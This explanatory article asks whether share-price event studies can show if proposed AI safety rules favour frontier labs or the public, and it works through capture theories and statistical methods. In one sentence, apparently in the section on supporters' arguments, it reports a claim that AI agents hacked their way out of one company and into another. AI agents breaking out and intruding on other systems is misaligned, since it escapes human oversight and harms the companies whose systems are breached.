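# Can market reactions show whether AI safety regulation benefits incumbents or the public?

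## What is the market-reaction test meant to settle?

A market-reaction test uses share prices to judge who benefits from a regulation. When a government announces or drops a rule, investors revise what they expect the affected companies to earn, and those companies' shares rise or fall. Economists have studied these price changes for decades in other regulated industries, often to find out whether a rule that officials said would protect the public also protected the companies under it.

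The same doubt now applies to AI safety regulation, meaning legal duties meant to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI models. A developer might have to assess a model's risks, let outsiders test it, or hold it back if it fails. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, but several heads of AI companies were asking for one, which is a large part of why people are suspicious.

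### The case that safety rules protect the big labs

The latest round of this dispute began on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation. The outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", which means industry influence that makes a rule or regulator serve the industry, or part of it, instead of the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the capture Sacks alleges as rules that large companies can afford and startups can't.

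The underlying argument is about fixed costs, since an audit costs roughly the same however much a company sells. Sacks wrote that big labs can absorb such costs, especially when they sell a single model family, and that the scheme fails for the many small custom models that businesses now build. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion. As an invented example, if compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of that revenue on it, while a startup with annual sales of $50 million would spend 40%.

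Sacks had made a different argument in September, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the leading edge, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that they were asking for antitrust relief, an approval process and evaluators to police companies behind the frontier because they wanted a cartel, and because they already faced huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. A column in the same outlet, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), added that a large lab should prefer audits to liability, because an audit is a fixed cost while liability grows with what a product does. The column also named Meta as a likely loser, since its freely downloadable models compete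 with the closed ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

The "just slow down" argument is flawed because a lab that slows alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Amodei says he wants a law because only a law binds everyone. That reason is equally compatible with a sincere fear of the technology and with a cartel, which also needs someone to punish members who cheat.

On 14 September 2026, President Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), treats this as a jibe at the executives' business sense, and Trump probably meant it that way. But the question invites another answer, that industry leaders never do this, so these executives must expect to survive the regulation they are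 asking for, or even profit from it. Vice President JD Vance came closer to saying so the same day, in remarks quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), when he said that labs begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

### The case that the rules restrain them

Supporters of AI safety regulation argue that a developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid bears only part of the damage, so it will take less care than the public would want. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wants developers to show "someone who can say no" that they can control a system before they build it. Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* also reports why Aguirre thinks the labs changed their position.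 He says they thought they had the technology under control until a group of AI agents hacked its way out of one company and into another.

Amodei answers the charge of capture by pointing to who would have to comply. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. One example was SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below $500 million in what Amodei describes as revenue or training costs. Amodei also argued that stricter testing for the best models, and a managed pace for them alone, would hurt the frontier labs' business and help companies that are catching up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's November proposal as leaving existing liability intact, on the principle that compliance with a safety law should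 not shield a company from being sued. If Congress wrote the law that way, the Townhall column's complaint about liability would be much weaker.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, makes a looser argument and concedes more. Kahn's view is that a rule may give incumbents some advantage and still be worth having. Big restaurant chains, for example, probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than a family diner does, but San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and customers are better off with the rules.

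Neither camp denies that compliance has fixed costs, and both say that small firms should not bear them. They disagree about where the line between large and small should fall, and whether it would stay there. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that would class any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks worried that this threshold would eventually cover far smaller companies. A threshold based on company revenue would not have that problem in the same way, but safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long warned about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Exempting small firms to answer the charge of regulatory capture therefore weakens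 the safety case for the rule.

Some critics say Anthropic's proposed rules are too heavy for its rivals, while others say they are too light for Anthropic itself. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about a leaked Anthropic bill, apparently the same draft, because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the text. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar dismissed the November proposal as a nice blog post and called for an outright ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

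### Theories of regulation behind the dispute

The supporters' argument belongs to the public-interest theory of regulation, the older view in economics, which holds that government steps in to correct market failures. For example, a factory does not pay for the smoke it puts into other people's lungs, and a buyer cannot always tell a safe product from a dangerous one. Under this theory, the producers of the harm should usually lose money from a rule, because it makes them bear costs they used to leave to others.

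George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued the opposite, that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give a company things it cannot get by itself, and control over who may enter the market is among the most valuable. A handful of firms with a lot at stake will organise and lobby for it, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't organise against it. The Townhall column gives a textbook example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years.

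Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made the bargain less one-sided. Peltzman's regulator chooses a price $p$ to maximise political support $M(p, \pi)$, which falls as customers pay more and rises with the industry's profit $\pi$. Profit depends on the price, $\pi = f(p)$. At the best choice

$$f'(p) = -\frac{M_p}{M_\pi} > 0$$

where $M_p$ and $M_\pi$ are the changes in support from a slightly higher price and a slightly higher profit. Because $f'(p)$ is still positive, a higher price would bring the industry more profit, and the regulator declines to grant it. Even a regulator who cares about nothing except political support stops short of the price that a cartel would pick.

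Peltzman drew a further implication that matters here. Regulation should raise profits most in industries that start out competitive, and should cut them in industries that start out near monopoly, where customers have the most to win back. Which of these is AI? The critics do not agree among themselves. Sacks calls the frontier a duopoly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also warns of capture, describes the market as contestable, with the lead passing among five or six companies and another ten close behind. If Sacks has the market right, then Peltzman's model points towards rules that squeeze the two leaders, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears. (The model is about prices, and safety duties fit it only loosely, so this shouldn't carry much weight.)

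*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes the mechanism that best fits Sacks's fixed-cost argument. In their model, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of smaller firms. Suppose a new rule, for instance, raises everyone's costs, but the fringe's by more. The fringe sells less, the market price rises, and the dominant firm picks up some of the fringe's customers. The dominant firm gains as long as the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. A company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, so its complaints about the expense don't show whether the rule hurts it overall. The exemptions that Amodei describes would prevent this, because they leave the small firms' costs unchanged.

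Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", also from 1983, explains how such a rule might find enough political support to pass. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted one because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The R Street Institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and established developers to the bootleggers, though it grants that many of the advocates are sincere and that the companies may share their concerns. If someone can sincerely believe in a rule and also benefit from it commercially, then finding out what Amodei really thinks won't show what the rule would do.

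### What would count as capture

The labs' involvement in a policy does not prove regulatory capture, though critics often treat it as proof. Drawing on the social-science literature, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. Under this definition, a good law that a company persuaded a legislature to pass is not capture, nor is a bad law that industry did not influence.

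They also interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or no rules, which is the opposite of Sacks's fear and much closer to the complaint about Anthropic's leaked bill. Most did not think capture had already happened. The sample is small and the interviews predate nearly every event in this dispute, so the finding is better evidence of the different things capture can mean than of what is happening in Washington in 2026. The experts also named 14 different goals that AI regulation might serve. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but there was much less agreement on the other goals, so anyone who wants to show that a rule goes against the public interest has to specify which goals they mean by it.

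### Why statements from companies do not settle it

California's SB 1047 shows how little we can learn from what companies say. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Developers could also have faced legal action if their failure to take care led to catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

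Most large labs did not act as though the bill would benefit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. Amodei now says the company was "ambivalent" and objected that the exemption line was too low. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough to fall under the bill, supported it. Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fought it in the name of startups, though it would not have covered most of them.

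Each of these positions has more than one plausible explanation. OpenAI may have opposed the bill because it would have been costly, as the public-interest theory predicts. Or perhaps it wanted a softer federal law. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and its letter against SB 1047 a year later argued that the federal government should set the rules. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, but he was also trying to catch up with a rival he was suing. The investors may have been right that costs would be passed on to startups that build on large models, or they may have been protecting their stakes in bigger companies. Wei and colleagues note that some accusations of capture also seem to serve the accuser. Everyone involved can easily make claims they don't believe, and a company that expects to gain from a rule has good reason to complain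 about it in public.

### What a share price adds

Investors are in a different position, because they lose money when they are wrong. In the simplest account, a company's value is the sum of the profits that investors expect it to earn, with later profits discounted because people would rather have money sooner:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[\pi_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $E[\pi_t]$ is the profit that investors expect in year $t$ and $r$ is the discount rate. News about a rule changes the expected profits, and the share price moves as soon as traders have taken the news into account, years before the rule affects any company's accounts. If the price rises on news that a rule has become more likely, investors expect the company to gain from the rule, and if it falls, they expect the company to lose.

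Suppose investors value a lab at $900 billion and learn that a safety law will certainly pass. They expect compliance to cost the lab $2 billion a year permanently. At a discount rate of 10%, that reduces its value by $20 billion, or 2.2%. Now suppose they also expect the law to keep out competitors who would have taken $3 billion a year of the lab's profit. That adds $30 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion, so the share price should rise by about 1.1%. The method is attractive because the share price reflects only the net effect, so researchers don't have to estimate the compliance costs and the lost competition separately, or rely on the company's claims about either. In practice, researchers first subtract the part of the price change explained by the wider market, which leaves the "abnormal return".

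Applied to the dispute over AI, the test uses share prices to gauge how investors would answer Trump's question. If investors think the rules Amodei wants would bankrupt the labs, news of those rules should lower the labs' share prices. If they share Sacks's view, the same news should raise those prices, or at least hurt the labs less than it hurts smaller competitors. Either result would be evidence about which companies gain, but not about whether the public does. It also wouldn't show that the companies brought the rule about, which is one of the two conditions that Wei and colleagues set for capture. A rule can even enrich shareholders by making the product better, and Sacks himself says that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably.

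### Which companies the test can reach

An incumbent is a firm already established in the regulated market. A challenger is a smaller or newer firm that competes with incumbents or might enter. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten such firms in the United States, with development costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These categories overlap. Meta is one of the largest companies in the world and an incumbent by ordinary standards, but the Townhall column treats it as a challenger that is a few months behind the leaders and gives its models away.

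The test also requires a share price, which the labs at the centre of the argument lacked until the middle of 2026. Investors could buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and in Meta and Microsoft, but those companies earn most of their money from things other than AI. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November. OpenAI remains private. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman has put off a listing until at least 2027, citing safety concerns.

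## How do researchers measure a share-price reaction to a rule?

Researchers use an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return it would probably have earned without the news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to a 1933 paper by James Dolley, who studied 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. Economists later began subtracting the movement of the whole market, and by the late 1960s they had essentially the method in use today. G. William Schwert explained in 1981 how to apply it to regulation, and Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization* notes that many studies have since followed his suggestion.

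Researchers can easily calculate a price change, but it is hard to tell whether the change is larger than the share's usual daily movement. This is harder for rules than for most company news.

### From prices to a verdict

The researcher first chooses an event, which for AI is an oversight action, meaning a public decision or announcement that changes which rules AI developers expect to face. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) stresses that the right date is the day investors first learn the news. If a newspaper prints a leaked bill on Monday and the sponsor publishes it on Thursday, the event date is Monday.

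The event window is the period over which the researcher measures the reaction. It often covers the day of the announcement and the day after, because some news comes out after the exchange closes. Ekkayokkaya and colleagues advise keeping it as short as possible. Each extra day adds noise and the risk of a confounding event, other news that could explain the same price change. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018), in *The Logic & Limits of Event Studies*, point out that an event study measures only the net response to everything investors learned in the window. Shares tend to react within minutes, so prices from within the day may separate the effects of two announcements made hours apart, but an event study alone cannot separate the effects of announcements made at the same moment.

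Researchers estimate how the share normally moves from an earlier period, called the estimation window. MacKinlay mentions 120 trading days as a typical length and uses 250 in a worked example. The estimation window should end before the event window starts, so that the reaction doesn't affect the estimate of normal movement.

Over the estimation window, the researcher fits the market model:

$$R_t = a + bR_{m,t} + e_t$$

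Here $R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$, the percentage change in its price since the previous close. $R_{m,t}$ is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant $a$ is the share's average return on a day when the index does not move, and $b$ is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%. The error $e_t$ is the rest of the share's return that day. Researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ with a standard regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The standard deviation of those errors, $s$, is the share's daily noise.

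The abnormal return on a day in the event window is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns over a window of $L$ days gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR:

$$AR_t = R_t - (a + bR_{m,t}), \qquad CAR = \sum_{t=1}^{L} AR_t, \qquad z = \frac{CAR}{s\sqrt{L}}$$

The last expression is the test. It divides the reaction by the noise one would expect over $L$ days, which grows with the square root of $L$ because daily errors partly cancel. If the news had no effect and the errors follow a normal curve, $z$ falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result outside that range statistically significant. (The estimates of $a$ and $b$ are not exact either, which adds a little more noise, but with a long estimation window it hardly matters.)

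Suppose a company's shares close at $200 the day before a regulator announces a new testing rule, and the estimation window gives $a$ = 0.05%, $b$ = 1.3 and $s$ = 1.5%.

| Day | Closing price | Actual return | Index return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | $193.00 | −3.50% | −1.00% | −1.25% | −2.25% |
| Day after | $191.07 | −1.00% | +0.20% | +0.31% | −1.31% |

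The CAR is −3.56%. If the company was worth $500 billion beforehand, that is a loss of about $18 billion. The noise over two days is 1.5% × √2 = 2.12%, so $z$ is −1.68, and the result is not significant.

A researcher who had committed in advance to looking only for a fall could have used a one-sided test, which puts all 5% in the lower tail and moves the cut-off to −1.645. The same result would then be statistically significant. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick think courts should use one-sided tests in fraud cases, where the plaintiff always alleges a movement in one direction. For AI rules the two-sided test makes more sense, because the capture theory and the public-interest theory predict opposite reactions. By that test an $18 billion loss is unproven here, though it might well be real.

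### Many firms, one date

Most event studies examine company news, which reaches different firms on different days. MacKinlay's example covers 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. On days of good news, shares earned an average abnormal return of 0.97%, with a standard error (the likely size of the sampling error) of only 0.10%. Individual shares' returns are much noisier than this average, but the noise in one company's returns in April has little to do with the noise in another's in July, so it averages out.

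The effect of a rule is harder to measure. Investors may have anticipated it during months of debate, so it is often unclear which date to study. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tested twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 and found "surprisingly little ability" to detect their effects. A rule also affects a whole industry at once, which is a problem even when the date is clear. If chip supplies or interest-rate fears also moved the whole industry's shares that day, averaging over more companies won't remove the error.

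For $N$ shares that each have noise $s$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of every pair, the standard error of the average abnormal return is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

If five AI shares each have daily noise of 2% and a correlation of 0.4 with one another, the standard error of their average return is 1.44%. Ignoring the correlation and dividing 2% by √5 gives only 0.89%. An average abnormal fall of 2% would then have a $z$ of −2.2 and look significant, when the correct $z$ is −1.4, which is not significant. Adding more companies soon makes little difference, because with a correlation of 0.4 the standard error never drops below 1.26%, however many shares are included.

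The simpler remedy, which fits Schwert's approach, is to treat the companies as one portfolio. The researcher averages their returns each day, fits the market model to the average, and uses the portfolio's past noise in the test. The shares also moved together in the estimation window, so that noise already includes the correlation and the researcher doesn't have to estimate $\rho$.

But a portfolio hides differences between companies. If a rule raised the value of two incumbents by 2% and lowered the value of two challengers by 2%, the average reaction would be zero. Several economists, Binder among them, developed a joint-equation method in the early 1980s that avoids this. Each firm $i$ gets its own equation:

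$$R_{i,t} = a_i + b_iR_{m,t} + g_iD_t + e_{i,t}$$

$D_t$ equals 1 on the event day and 0 otherwise, so $g_i$ is firm $i$'s abnormal return. The researcher estimates all the equations together, along with the correlations between their errors, and can then test whether every $g_i$ is zero, whether their average is zero, or whether the incumbents' $g_i$ differ from the challengers'. MacKinlay warns that the test of whether every $g_i$ is zero is often unreliable in small samples and has little power against realistic effects. Its power is spread over every possible pattern of gains and losses, including many that no theory predicts.

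Comparing two groups of companies gives a more precise estimate, and correlation between their shares helps because movements common to all the shares cancel out. Suppose the researcher has five incumbents and five challengers, again with 2% noise and a correlation of 0.4 between every pair. The average reaction of all ten has a standard error of 1.36%, while the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 0.98%. A study of AI rules therefore has a better chance of detecting which group gained relative to the other than whether the industry gained.

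Kundu (2024), in *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value*, used this kind of comparison on Donald Trump's election in 2016, which few investors had expected and which made deregulation much more likely. Over the next ten trading days, shares in the most regulated US industries returned about 4% more than shares in the least regulated ones, after standard adjustments. Because the result was a surprise, it is clear when expectations changed, but the election also changed what investors expected about taxes, trade and public spending. Kundu controlled for companies' tax rates, their dependence on imports and several other differences, and checked that the result survived methods that allow for same-day correlation, but conceded that other explanations are hard to rule out. A useful further check is to repeat the comparison on hundreds of ordinary days. Returns for different groups of companies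 often differ by several percent for reasons unrelated to any rule, so a gap after an election or a speech should be unusually large compared with the gaps on those days.

### One firm and one event

When the question is about a single company, researchers cannot average across companies or compare two groups. Elsas and Schoch (2019) note in *Single Firm / Single Event-Analyses* that researchers can then judge the reaction only by how much that company's share price varied over time.

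The usual cut-off of 1.96 also depends on the normal curve, which share returns don't follow closely. Extreme days are more common than the curve implies, and large falls and large rises may not be equally common. In a big sample these departures mostly average out, but with one observation they directly affect the test's result. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* (Gelbach, Helland and Klick, 2013) tested the standard approach on a broad set of US shares from 2000 to 2007. The approach did poorly both at avoiding false positives and at detecting real effects.

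Their replacement, the SQ test (for "sample quantile"), uses the firm's own past abnormal returns instead of the normal curve. The researcher fits the market model as before, then sorts the abnormal returns for every day in the estimation window from lowest to highest. The cut-off for a fall at the 5% level is the value that 5% of those returns were below. A two-sided test uses the lowest and highest 2.5% instead.

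Fisch, Gelbach and Klick applied the test to Halliburton, an oil-services company whose investors had sued it for allegedly misleading them, mostly about its asbestos liabilities. With 593 ordinary days and daily noise of 1.745%, the one-sided cut-off was −2.87% using the normal curve and −3.08% using the sorted list. The gap is small, but Halliburton was then worth about $17.6 billion, so it came to nearly $40 million.

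The case also shows how much other choices can affect the result. The lawsuit concerned six dates. On one of them, 4 December 2001, Halliburton's abnormal return was −3.6%. Only 16 of the 593 ordinary days were worse, so the probability of seeing such a day by chance was 2.7%. That would be significant if it were the only date tested, but testing six dates increases the chance of a false positive, and the standard correction for this raised the figure to 7.9%. The researchers then allowed for the share's noise to change from day to day. Early December had been fairly calm, while most of the worse days had come in turbulent periods, so the figure fell to 3.0%. The trial court had found no significant reaction on that date.

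Both adjustments matter for AI. If a researcher tests each of 20 oversight actions at the 5% level and none of them affected share prices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. AI shares also go through very turbulent periods. In an example from Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, a share's noise is usually 1% but has doubled to 2% by the event day. A test that still assumes 1% then gives a false alarm 21% of the time instead of 5%.

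The SQ test needs a long price history, because a history of 40 trading days has only one day in each 2.5% tail. Anthropic's shares have not yet traded for that long. For new shares, researchers sometimes set $a$ to zero and $b$ to one, so they just subtract the index return. MacKinlay recommends this only when nothing better is available, because it can bias the result.

### How large a reaction has to be

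Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect, and it is very low for a single large AI company. If a company is worth $4 trillion and its shares have daily noise of 2%, a one-day abnormal return is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2%, or about 3.9%. That is a change of about $157 billion in the company's value.

Few safety rules would plausibly change one company's value by that much. The permanent compliance cost in the earlier example took $20 billion off a lab's value, which is 0.5% of $4 trillion. A test on one share has about a 6% chance of detecting an effect of that size, according to MacKinlay's calculations. The same test would give a false positive 5% of the time if the rule had no effect.

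If a rule lowered the company's value by 3.9%, or $157 billion, the test would detect the effect only half the time, because noise would be as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. The true effect would have to be about 5.6%, or $224 billion, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Adding more companies would help a great deal if their errors were independent. The middle column below shows MacKinlay's figures for a true effect of 2%, with 2% noise per share. The last column repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.4 between those errors.

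| Number of shares | Chance of detection, independent errors | Chance of detection, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 61% | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 35% |

A study of 20 companies that all react to one announcement provides much less information than its sample size suggests, closer to what two or three companies would provide. Including several separate oversight actions would add more information than including several dozen more companies.

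Shortening the window also helps. With 50 independent shares and an effect of 1%, MacKinlay finds a 94% chance of detection with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns. For a single share with 2% daily noise, a ten-day window like Kundu's would raise the cut-off from 3.9% to 12.4%. But a short window only works if the researcher knows when the news arrived.

When a test has low power, an insignificant result is very little evidence that a rule had no effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (2015) argues that courts should make expert witnesses report the power of their tests, and should not let a party claim "no price impact" based on a test that was unlikely to detect one. Fisch and Gelbach (2021), in *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation*, agree that power in such cases is typically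 quite low. They also question the 5% significance threshold, which courts borrowed from academic journals and doesn't match any legal standard of proof.

When a study has low statistical power, its significant results exaggerate the true effect. If the true effect is 2% and the standard error is also 2%, only estimates beyond 3.9% are significant at the 5% level, so every significant estimate is at least about twice the true effect. A reader who sees only the significant results will greatly overestimate how much investors care about AI rules.

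Reporting a range is more informative. If the $4 trillion company had an abnormal return of −0.5%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about $177 billion to a gain of about $137 billion. That interval is consistent with both very large compliance costs and very large profits from a cartel, so the finding would not support either side in the dispute over capture.

### Why AI shares need a second benchmark

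Some of the noise in AI shares comes from model releases and changes in cloud companies' spending plans, which tend to move these shares together. A broad index captures only part of that movement. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats announcements of new AI-agent capabilities as events to study, but in a study of rules, such an announcement is a confounding event.

The natural fix is to add the return on a basket of AI shares, $R_{AI,t}$, to the market model:

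$$R_t = a + bR_{m,t} + cR_{AI,t} + e_t$$

The coefficient $c$ measures how strongly the share moves with the AI sector after accounting for the wider market. MacKinlay finds that extra benchmarks usually add little, except when all the firms in a sample belong to one industry. Halliburton's shares, for example, moved almost one for one with those of its industry peers, and once Fisch, Gelbach and Klick had included the peers, the S&P 500 added nothing useful. On 4 December 2001 the shares fell by only 0.7%, but the sector's performance that day implied a 2.9% rise, so the abnormal return was −3.6%. On 30 October they had fallen by 5.2%, but the sector benchmarks explained all but 0.9 points of that fall.

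*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) provides direct evidence that exposure to AI is more than exposure to technology shares in general. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The paper combines weekly growth in text processed, money spent and number of users into one "AI factor", then measures how closely each company's shares moved with it. From January 2024 to April 2026, the fifth of companies with the highest exposure beat the fifth with the lowest by about 0.6% a week. The gap was still 0.35% a week when the researchers controlled for semiconductor shares in measuring exposure, and 0.53% when they controlled for AI and robotics funds.

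The result on model releases matters more for event studies. In the five days around releases by the leading labs, high-exposure shares beat low-exposure ones by 1.7%. The gap fell to 0.9% after adjustment for the standard factors in finance, and the evidence for this smaller figure is weaker. The 1.7% gap is about as large as many plausible effects of a rule. If a lab releases a model in the same week as a Senate hearing, a study that adjusts only for the S&P 500 could easily attribute the release's effect to the hearing.

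The new benchmark could make the estimate much more precise. In the earlier example, five AI shares each had 2% noise and a correlation of 0.4. If that correlation comes entirely from one shared AI influence and the benchmark removes it, the noise in each share drops to 1.55% and the remaining errors are independent. The standard error of the five-share average then falls from 1.44% to 0.69%. The real gain would be smaller, because no basket tracks that influence perfectly.

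The benchmark can also remove the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a rule lowers the value of every AI company by 3% on a day when the wider market is flat. The AI basket also falls by 3%, so a share with $c$ equal to 1 has an expected return of −3% and an abnormal return of zero. The researcher then finds no effect, even though the rule lowered the share's value. The effect is partly removed when one company makes up a large part of the basket. If a company that makes up 30% of the basket falls by 4% while the others don't move, the basket falls by 1.2%, and the company's measured loss shrinks to 2.8%.

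Measuring a lab's return against a basket of AI companies can even reverse the sign of the reaction. If the rule lowers a leading lab's share price by 2% and the average AI company's by 3%, the lab's abnormal return is +1%. Someone looking for regulatory capture might conclude that the rule had made the lab's shareholders richer, when they had lost 2%. The +1% correctly measures how the lab did relative to other AI companies, not whether its shareholders gained.

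Researchers can leave the companies subject to the rule out of the basket, but it is hard to find AI companies that a serious rule wouldn't affect. Chipmakers don't train frontier models, but a law that slowed training would reduce their orders. A benchmark based on AI use, like Borri and colleagues' factor, avoids part of the problem, because a fall in share prices doesn't automatically change how much people use AI that day. But their factor is weekly, which is too slow for a two-day window, and its data come from OpenRouter, which handles only about 2% of the world's AI use and probably overrepresents developers.

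It is safest to report two abnormal returns, one measured against the market alone and one against the market plus an AI basket, and to list the companies in the basket. In the example above, the lab's figures would be −2% and +1%. The first estimates what its shareholders lost, though it includes the effect of any other AI news that day. The second estimates how the lab performed relative to its sector.

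## How can the test handle rules that investors saw coming?

Share prices respond only to surprises, and few laws are a surprise by the time they pass. Investors read the drafts, follow the votes and predict the outcome, so share prices already reflect much of a law's effect by the day it is enacted.

The expected reaction to a piece of news is roughly

$$r = (p_1 - p_0) \times k$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities that investors give to enactment before and after the news, and $k$ is the percentage change in the company's value if enactment were certain instead of impossible. Suppose a law would cut a company's value by 20%, and the filing of the bill raises its chance of passing from 2% to 4%. The expected return is 0.02 × −20%, or −0.4%. A share with daily noise of 2% moves by more than that on about five days in six, so the reaction is invisible. If investors were already 95%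 sure that the same law would pass, the shares would fall by only about 1% when the president signed it.

Anticipation can also reverse the sign of the price reaction. Suppose investors are certain that Congress will pass one of two laws, and think them equally likely. The strict one would cost a lab 10% of its value and the mild one 2%, so the lab's shares already trade 6% lower. If Congress passes the mild law, the shares rise by about 4%. A critic could take that rise as evidence of regulatory capture, although the law costs the lab's shareholders 2%.

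### A ban with long odds

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, is an extreme example of a severe bill with little chance of passing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The newspaper also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

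Suppose a law would halve an AI company's value, and the announcement raised its chance of passing from 1% to 2%. The predicted fall is only 0.5%, so we should expect no visible reaction in AI shares even to a law that would devastate the industry. With 2% daily noise, a measured return of zero is compatible with a true reaction anywhere from −3.9% to +3.9%. Dividing by the one-percentage-point change in probability gives a range of −390% to +390% for $k$, the law's full effect on the company's value. A share can't lose more than 100% of its value, so a flat day doesn't rule out a loss of any size.

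The bill also has two event dates. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders described it as forthcoming on 3 September, and the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. The earlier date is the better one to test, but OpenAI released its Astra model that day, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Given the 1.7% gap that Borri and colleagues found around model releases, the release could easily have hidden a 0.5% reaction to the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most to lose, also had no share price in September.

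### Following a bill over many dates

One remedy is to measure the market's reaction at every stage of a bill's progress instead of on a single day. The figures below are for an invented example in which a law would cut a company's value by 20%. Returns are percentages of what the company would be worth without the law.

| Stage | Chance of enactment before | Chance after | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
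| Sponsor files the bill | 2% | 4% | −0.4% |
| Committee approves it | 4% | 15% | −2.2% |
| First chamber passes it | 15% | 40% | −5.0% |
| Second chamber passes it | 40% | 80% | −8.0% |
| President signs it | 80% | 100% | −4.0% |

The returns add up to −19.6%, nearly the full effect. A researcher who knew the probabilities could do better than adding them up, by giving more weight to the days with the biggest changes in probability:

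$$\hat{k} = \frac{\sum_i \Delta p_i \, r_i}{\sum_i (\Delta p_i)^2}, \qquad SE(\hat{k}) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta p_i)^2}}$$

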